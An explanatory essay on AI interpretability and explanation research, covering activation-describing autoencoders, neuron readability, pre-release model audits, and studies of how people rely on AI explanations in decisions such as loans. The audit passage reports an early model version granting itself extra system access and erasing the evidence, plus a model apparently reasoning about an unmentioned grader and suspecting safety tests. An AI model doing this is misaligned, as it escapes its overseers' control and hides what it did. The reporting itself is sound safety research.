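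An analyst who searches through enough neurons will also find patterns that mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field to neuroscience in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places checked. If an engineer at the bank tests 450,000 neurons for a link with refusals, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching by accident, about 450 will match even if the network has learned nothing.

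Meloux and colleagues report that attribution methods, dictionaries and even some tests that intervene in the network have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each finding against a specific alternative and state how uncertain it is. An easy first check would be to run the same analysis on a random network and see whether the explanation looks just as convincing.

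### Describing activations in words

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which presents a method for describing a model's activations in sentences instead of graphs. A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes the activations from one layer at one point in a text and writes a short description. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to reproduce the activations. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of the preceding text, then reward the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activations.

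The share of the variation that survives the round trip is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

The autoencoders in the paper reproduced 60% to 80% of the variation in one layer of the network, so 20% to 40% was lost. The method does not cover the other layers.

To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the activations at the line break suggested that the model was going to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in this description with a mouse, its carrots with cheese and "habit" with "house". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme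 as intended about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house". The other attempts may have failed because the plan was also present in other layers or at other points in the text, or because the reconstruction was poor.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring fragments and confirm them by other means.

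In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) substantially reduced false claims about the text by adding a short final phase of training in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that results on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training, but by round 500 the descriptions had become worse at revealing, for example, which technique the model had used for a maths problem, even though the reconstructions were still improving.

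That divergence supports Šekrst and Geld's objection that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Suppose the verbaliser writes this about the loan applicant: "The text mentions a recent change of address, and the model is treating this as a sign of unreliability." The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to reproduce the activation, but the applicant wants to know the second half. If the verbaliser wrote "a sign of ambition" instead, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed numbers, whether or not they were true.

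When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from a description, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score responds to truth to some extent. But deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score is higher when claims are closer to the subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually closest. The deletions also tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise distinguishes good reconstruction from the truth of individual claims, and finds that the two do not always go together in practice.

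The objection holds for the score, but it matters less to people who use the descriptions only as leads. The rabbit experiment checked a description by its effect on the model's behaviour. The objection matters most where no such check exists, as when a description suggests that the model suspects a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions more often in safety tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that only registers artificial-looking prompts would follow the same pattern.

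### Are single neurons readable after all?

Dictionaries and verbalisers both work around the supposed problem that single neurons are unreadable. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence for this problem. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. In one famous example, an image network appeared to store the concept of a car across several dog neurons for later layers to retrieve. On re-examination, no later neuron used that combination.

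Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. When a neuron responded to different things, those things usually had a common origin. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

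A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested another Qwen model, which sends each fragment of text to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. A model that saw only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description reversed 73% of the damage caused by switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could have been restored. The descriptions missed the behaviour that accounts for the other 27%. The researchers accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

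Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) partly reconciles the two views by separating what activates a neuron from what it adds to the model's output. To identify what a neuron adds, Shone and Dunlap used a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words. One neuron in a Llama model was active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but their answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron contributed "John" to both.

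Shone and Dunlap confirmed that facts are spread across many neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

These findings weaken the earlier view without refuting all of it. Bricken and colleagues had also given a reason to expect mixed neurons even without superposition. Imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common concepts, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron responds only to the first concept, the model gets that word right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two of the concepts, the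 model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron. This argument does not determine which two concepts share the neuron, and Cammarata's point is that they are usually related.

A network may also be hard to understand as a whole even when its parts are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in error within 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each fragment of text rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse, keeping about 18% of its active neurons instead of 8%, if one counts an always-on expert that the test left untouched. Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect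 labels, someone would still have to summarise how they combined to produce a decision such as refusing a loan.

Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers wanted to look inside models partly to anticipate problems in situations unlike the training data. A neuron's label comes from texts already collected, so it may not hold in such situations. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the results apply to models with unpublished designs, but expects at least some to apply.

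### Who can use these methods now?

The main users of interpretability tools are the laboratories that build the models, and several have become less ambitious about explaining everything. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its system card, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more reasoning that they don't write out, Anthropic has more need for tools that inspect activations directly.

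Anthropic has used such tools to audit several models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This clue led staff to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another case, the model repeated its earlier answer instead of using a software tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it was relying on a stored answer, and a graph of the kind used for the Dallas question confirmed this.

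The investigation of Claude Mythos Preview covered a case in which an early version of the model found a way to give itself more access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, staff found cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned.

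These findings gave Anthropic evidence about its models before release, but did not by themselves settle whether to release them. The finding of faulty training data was the most solid, because staff could inspect the data and see the error. The suggestion that the model wanted to avoid detection is harder to confirm, and outsiders who read it in a system card can't check it against the activations.

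Outside researchers can use some of the same methods on models whose weights are public, and Anthropic has released autoencoders for several of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons in such models detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor discover behaviours hidden in a model through extra training. A bank could try this with an open model it runs on its own computers, but if it rents a model, it normally receives only text and would need the provider's help.

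### Could this explain the refusal?

The applicant wants to know what would have changed the verdict, and descriptions of activations have so far been a poor way to answer such questions. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. They then had another language model judge this from a description of Qwen3-8B's activations.

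Its success rate did not improve after the first 100 rounds of training, and changes that improved the descriptions for most other tasks did not help. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several methods of reading activations, including this one, did no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

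Before a bank could use internal analysis in a refusal letter, it would have to show that the analysis correctly predicts which changes to an application would reverse the refusal. It could take a few thousand past refusals, use the analysis to predict whether a longer time at the same address would have reversed each one, then rerun the model with that change and count the errors. The bank would also have to know how often the real cause of a refusal lay in the part of the computation that the method misses. It would then need to translate internal concepts into facts the applicant can check, because an applicant who reads that "the model represented financial instability" can't tell which figure in her application to correct or improve.

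But if the bank can rerun the model, it can answer her question about her address without looking inside. Internal analysis would be more useful for finding influences that nobody had thought to test. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. The activations of a bank's model might also contain signs that English is not the applicant's first language, even if neither its verdict nor its chain of thought mentions this. The bank or its regulator would then have a reason to test whether her language counted against her, by correcting the English in her letter, leaving every fact the same and running the application again.

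## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

An explanation with each recommendation should help a loan officer tell good recommendations from bad. Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of analyses that language models write for decision-makers, measures two ways people fall short of this goal. Overreliance is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the person adopts, and underreliance is the share of its right decisions that the person rejects.

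An explanation can increase trust without doing much for appropriate reliance. Suppose the officer alone judges 70 of 100 applications correctly, the bank's model judges 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. Whenever she does not accept the model's advice, she uses her own judgement. If she accepts half of the advice regardless of whether it is right, she makes 40 correct decisions by following the model and 35 by herself, or 75 in total. Now suppose the bank adds explanations:

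| How she uses the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of it | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 75 |
| Accepts four fifths of it | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 78 |
| Accepts 90% of right and 40% of wrong advice | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 86 |

In the last row she rejects 20 recommendations and judges 14 of those applications correctly herself. Adding the 72 correct recommendations she accepts gives a score of 86. She accepts 80 recommendations in both of the last two rows, so the eight extra correct decisions come entirely from accepting more of the correct ones. Trusting the model more across the board could never raise her score above 80, the score for accepting everything. If the model were right on only 60 applications, accepting four fifths of its recommendations instead of half would even lower her score, from 65 to 62.

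A rise in accuracy does not show that people have become better at spotting errors, since they may just be accepting more advice from a system that is usually right. The most useful experiments report separately how often people accept right and wrong advice, which some experiments cannot do. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so it could not test whether explanations lead people to accept wrong advice.

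### The average effect is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options, such as whether a borrower would repay. People who received AI advice with an explanation outperformed people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of that benefit came from the advice. Adding an explanation to the advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 11.5 percentage points, as it was in one recent experiment, that improvement is about one extra correct decision in 100.

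Even that estimate may be too high. The benefit was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was not statistically significant. Haag found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar past cases, so a bank that switches from one type to another should not expect its officers' decisions to improve from that alone.

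Professionals show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map could easily be due to chance.

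People and models make different mistakes, so researchers hoped that together they would outperform either alone. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using product reviews and law-school admission questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations didn't add to the improvement because they led people to accept more of the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

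People working with AI rarely do better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that the combination did worse than that on average. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) summarises those results. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI and to fall short when the AI was better, and explanations made no difference. Better models make it harder for a person to improve the result. If the bank's model were right on 95 of 100 applications, even the selective officer in the last row of the table would get about 94 right, slightly fewer than if she had accepted all the model's recommendations.

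### Explanations written by language models

Many of the studies in these meta-analyses used bar charts or highlighted words as explanations. Language models instead write arguments, which people may find easier to follow and harder to resist. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had experience of buying used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw its written reasons, and they were right about 3 percentage points more often. But even the best of the four groups was right only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by accepting all the advice.

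In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard trivia questions each, with answers from an imaginary chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong, and half came with a paragraph of supporting details. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used maths, physics and chemistry exam problems that most participants could not solve. Half of the answers were again wrong. One group saw only the answers, while other groups also saw the model's chain of thought or a separately written argument for each answer.

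The table gives the share of advice that people accepted without and with an explanation:

| Study | Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Written reasons | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% |
| Kim and colleagues | Supporting details | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% |
| Palod and colleagues | Chain of thought | 60% → 75% | 54% → 54% |

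Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. But in their results, people who saw the chain of thought accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. In every row of their results table, acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, which suggests that readers got some useful information from the explanations. The evidence for this is weak, however. Palod and colleagues had only about 25 people in each group, and Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice.

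*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that none of three explanation styles (neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive) significantly changed people's accuracy compared with showing them the AI's prediction alone. The 320 participants predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course, with predictions and explanations from GPT-4o to help them. People followed the AI more often when it gave neutral explanations, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style did not raise reliance further, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing, but it slowed them down. *From Text to Trust* also found that adding a language model's analysis to AI advice did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance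 or underreliance.

### Why explanations fail

One reason is that a language model can generate equally fluent arguments for wrong and right answers. In the study by Palod and colleagues, a different model wrote the arguments after the AI had answered, so they could not record how the AI reached its answer. Participants still said the arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the chains of thought.

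Participants judged 87% of the answers to be right when they found the chain of thought helpful, but only 36% when they found it unhelpful. Their verdicts were more accurate when they found it unhelpful (67% correct, compared with 56%), so the muddled chains of thought seem to have worked as a warning. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that people accepted 70% of Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent. In one contradictory answer, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. A bank that has a second model polish its explanations could therefore remove one of the few signs that an answer is wrong.

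Explanations can also fail to help experts notice that a model is bad. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed pneumonia too readily in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. The biased model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have revealed the bias, but clinicians who saw them still did 9.1 points worse than they had without AI. The difference of about two points between seeing the heat maps and not seeing them could have been due to chance.

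People may also treat a detail as evidence when it is not. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical data, as well as the overall advice. They accepted the overall advice more often when the two verdicts agreed, but did not become more cautious when the verdicts conflicted. The researchers had made the advice right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement did not make it more reliable. Participants had no obvious way to know this, and in a real system agreement may well indicate that the advice is more reliable. A bank should measure whether it does before showing the separate verdicts to officers.

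Too much information can be a problem even when all of it is true. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some participants could see how the model weighted each feature, and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at anticipating its predictions. But people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because the numbers distracted them from the apartment itself. Clinicians may react to overload differently. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review in which confusing or mentally demanding explanations either reduced clinicians' trust or had no effect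 on it.

Many people do not check the explanation at all, which may be a sensible use of their time. Suppose checking the reasons for one recommendation takes the loan officer four minutes, the model is wrong in one case in five, and she notices half of its errors when she checks. The time she spends for each error she catches is

4 minutes / (0.2 × 0.5) = 40 minutes

A reviewer who could decide an application by herself in three minutes would be better off ignoring the explanation. If checking it took 30 seconds and one recommendation in 10 was wrong, she would catch an error every five minutes. If the model improved to one error in 50, the same checks would take 25 minutes per error caught.

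Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with an AI that suggested which exit to choose. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes if they made checking the suggestion much quicker than solving the maze, but they did not reduce it on easy mazes, where people could quickly find the exit themselves. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money. This suggests that people sometimes accept an AI's advice without checking it to save effort, and that a bank encourages this when it gives its officers forty cases a day.

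### When an explanation is cheap to check

The maze results fit Fok and Weld's argument in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions mainly when they let people verify the answer. Most attributions don't let people do this. If the officer reads that a short time at the current address counted against the applicant, she learns something about the model, but not whether this applicant will repay. The attribution would probably look much the same if the recommendation were wrong. An attribution is more useful if it includes a fact she can check against the file in seconds, such as an income of £13,000 when the payslips add up to £30,000.

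Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations greatly improved people's accuracy on one kind of task but not on another. In both experiments, the AI was right on 60% of the questions. On verbal logic questions from the American law-school admission test, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while people who also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, more than the AI itself. Those who saw explanations agreed with 89% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only the answer. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. On puzzles that asked people to complete a pattern of shapes, written explanations did not improve accuracy beyond the AI's answer alone.

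The difference is probably because readers can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, but still have to match a description of shapes to the picture. The result needs repeating, though, because each group had only 20 people and the paper reports an identical test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, which suggests that one is a copying mistake. Explanations by human experts, which Cohen and colleagues took from the study by Bansal and colleagues, brought people to only 55.5%. The quality of the explanation may therefore matter as much as the type of task.

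The strongest claim that explanations help experts comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who had no AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues say the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

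Their detailed results do not support that explanation very well. Doctors who saw the reasoning followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses. Those who saw only a brief output followed between 25% and 31%, so seeing the reasoning did not make doctors more likely to reject an error. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. The reasoning group still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from better advice.

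A third group of radiologists received a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. Banks that give officers a ranked list of risk factors could have the same problem, since the most important fact about an applicant may not be on the list.

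### Changing the interface

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes two approaches to reducing overreliance: helping people understand the system and how reliable it is, and making them consider the evidence for themselves. Linking to sources is a simple way to do the second. In the trivia experiment, sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%. People's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, rose from 44.5% to 52.6%, compared with 47.7% for an explanation alone.

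Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Some who opened one wrote that they changed their answer because the source contradicted Theta. Others took the presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 said they rejected answers for having no links. Those people might have trusted irrelevant links just as much. The sources in the experiment were real and relevant, so the benefit may not carry over to a system that cites bad ones.

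Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which made people wait for the advice or click to get it. The 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace to make meals healthier. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and those who already enjoyed effortful thinking benefited most.

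Judging first may also make people ignore good advice. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved pattern puzzles, then saw the AI's answer and finally an explanation. They were right 37% of the time alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer, although the researchers had told them that the AI was usually right about 76% of the time. The odds that they would switch to a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment does not show that answering first caused people to rely too little on the AI. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed their own hypotheses and did little for those who had.

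Whether people should judge a case before or after seeing the model's recommendation probably depends on who makes the more serious mistakes. A bank whose officers accept bad recommendations should ask them to judge first, at least in a sample of cases. If the officers are much less accurate than the model and overrule it too often, judging first would make their decisions worse.

A bank could also show arguments for and against each recommendation. Palod and colleagues tried this with their exam problems. People who saw both sides accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% for people who saw only the answer. The two-sided group's overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for the group that saw the chain of thought, although the paper presents the two-sided format as the only one that really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.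 With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the drop from 54% to 47% is no larger than its standard error. The idea is plausible and simple enough to deserve a bigger trial.

People may also need practice to learn when to rely on a system's explanations. Berger and colleagues re-analysed the studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only 10 of 74 told participants the right answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people received both, the combination did better by an estimated 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. Marusich and colleagues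 gave feedback after every decision and explanations still did not help, although 26 cases, including practice, may be too few to learn from.

Loan officers rarely get such feedback in time, because a borrower may take years to default. The bank could train them on old loans with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong.

### When the aim is not a more accurate decision

Defenders of explanations reply that most of these experiments measure the wrong thing. The bank's engineers want to find faults in the model, and the refused applicant wants to know whether she has grounds to challenge the decision. An explanation could help them even if it didn't make the loan officer more accurate.

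There is some good evidence that explanations help people find faults in a model. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they deliberately trained a bad image model that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 suspected that it was using the snow. After LIME highlighted the parts of each image that had influenced the model, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

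A model's reliance on snow is easy to recognise once someone points it out, but other faults are harder to see. Adebayo and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, gave 54 people attribution maps from dog-breed classifiers, including some classifiers with planted defects. Participants mostly failed to identify the defective models from the maps and instead judged the models by whether their predictions were right.

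Specialists can misread the tools too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and a generalised additive model, an interpretable model whose results can be plotted as one curve per feature. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as badly filled-in missing values. The data scientists often took the charts at face value or rationalised odd patterns. In a follow-up survey of 197 others, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A bank could plant known faults in its own data and count how many its engineers find with and without the tool.

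There is less evidence on contesting decisions, and the best of it concerns disclosure of data more than explanations of models. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on a study in which 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with a trained helper. About a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score, about a fifth got at least one report changed after disputing it, and 13% saw their score change. The consumers had to see the entries and know which ones were wrong, but they didn't need to understand how the score worked.

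A refusal letter could make that search much shorter. If it says that the applicant's debts were the main reason, she knows which part of her credit report to check first. She knows her own debts better than the bank does, so she can check them easily and is likely to notice her namesake's loans at once. If the letter instead says that her time at her address counted against her, and the date is right, she has nothing to correct and cannot tell from her own case whether the rule is unfair.

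Researchers could test such letters by sending different versions to randomly chosen applicants, including some whose files contain a known mistake, and counting how many of them find the mistake and get the decision changed. They should also count how many people waste time challenging correct refusals, since a letter that encouraged everyone to complain would also lead people to find more mistakes.

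## Whose needs do current disclosures meet?

Organisations publish most of their disclosures about AI systems on websites, where they help only people who know they exist, can find them and can understand them. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, a survey published in November, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked three groups how well such information serves them. The participants were 250 end-users of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), 94 builders, who develop models or put them into products, and 56 policymakers, who work on AI policy or advise on it.

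The survey covered 13 features. People might see six of them while using a chatbot: a label on AI-generated text, a plain-language explanation, how confident the system is, limits on what to use it for, its sources, and the system prompt (the standing instructions it received). The other seven concern how the company runs the system: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental effects, independent audits, comparisons with other systems, privacy information, and a way to report errors or ask for a review.

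Participants rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. They also said whether an AI tool they had used recently, or used regularly, provided it. Smith and colleagues put both answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted:

gap = 100 × (mean importance − 1) / 4 − 100 × yes / (yes + no)

Suppose a group rates a feature 4.2 on average, which gives an importance of 80. If 30 people say their tool has the feature, 70 say it does not and 20 are unsure, its availability is 30%, counting only the people who said yes or no. The gap is then 50 points.

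| | End-users | Policymakers | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean importance | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| Mean availability | 46.9% | 60.2% | 65.1% |
| Mean gap, in points | 35.6 | 23.0 | 19.4 |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 30 | 29 |
| Current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 49% | 53% |
| Know of system cards | 29% | 68% | 73% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 70% | 76% |

(The mean gaps come from the note to the paper's main chart. Its text gives slightly lower figures.)

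The groups consider the features about equally important but differ in what they think current disclosures give them. Fewer than a third of end-users know of system cards, and those who do rate their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

The gap for confidence indicators is large in every group. A company could easily add one to a chatbot, but it might not help. One of the sample answers in the survey included the sentence "I am 96% confident that this answer is correct". That figure is useful only if about 96 of every 100 answers given with it are correct, and a language model can write the sentence even if nobody has checked whether that is true.

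What people want also depends on what they are doing. When the question was where the magnetic north pole is, 12% of end-users put usage limits among the three most useful features, compared with 44% when it was about the causes of a four-hour headache. Among builders, the share who picked at least one feature about how companies run their systems rose from 56% to 77% when they had to choose a model for a product.

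Lawmakers may have prioritized a disclosure that end-users care about less than policymakers do. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is mostly about telling people when an output is AI-generated. About a third of policymakers put knowing this among their top two priorities when they use AI, but only 13–15% of end-users and builders did.

### What the gap measures

Smith and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of builders' power, since builders have the most influence over which features exist and what form they take. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, an older survey of builders, is consistent with this interpretation. It found that builders focused more on accuracy and debugging than on helping users and affected people understand decisions.

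But some of the gap probably arises because builders know better than end-users where to look. Eighty percent of builders said privacy information was available, compared with only 66% of end-users, although many end-users presumably use the same few chatbots. If so, publishing more would not help the end-users who missed the information, but moving it to where they will see it might. Smith and colleagues accept that gaps can arise in this way and stress that they measured perceived availability.

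The sample also calls for caution. The researchers recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and 110 through their own professional networks, which supplied most of the policymakers. People who know AI transparency researchers are probably more likely than their colleagues to have heard of system cards, so the survey may exaggerate the gap between 29% and the other two groups' figures. Of the participants, 36% lived in the United States and 32% in South Africa, and only 12 people came from the poorer countries in the sample.

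Leaving out unsure answers matters most for the features that are hardest to see. For example, 121 of the 400 participants could not say whether their tool had independent audits. If 100 of the other 279 had answered yes, availability would count as 36%, though only 25% of all participants would have known of an audit. An audit that users have never heard of does little to help them decide whether to trust a chatbot, so the real gaps for such features may be larger than the reported ones.

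### The people with the most at stake

All the end-users in the survey had chosen to use an AI tool. The survey had no group for people like loan applicants, who do not choose the bank's model. A study of Australian government agencies comes closer to their situation.

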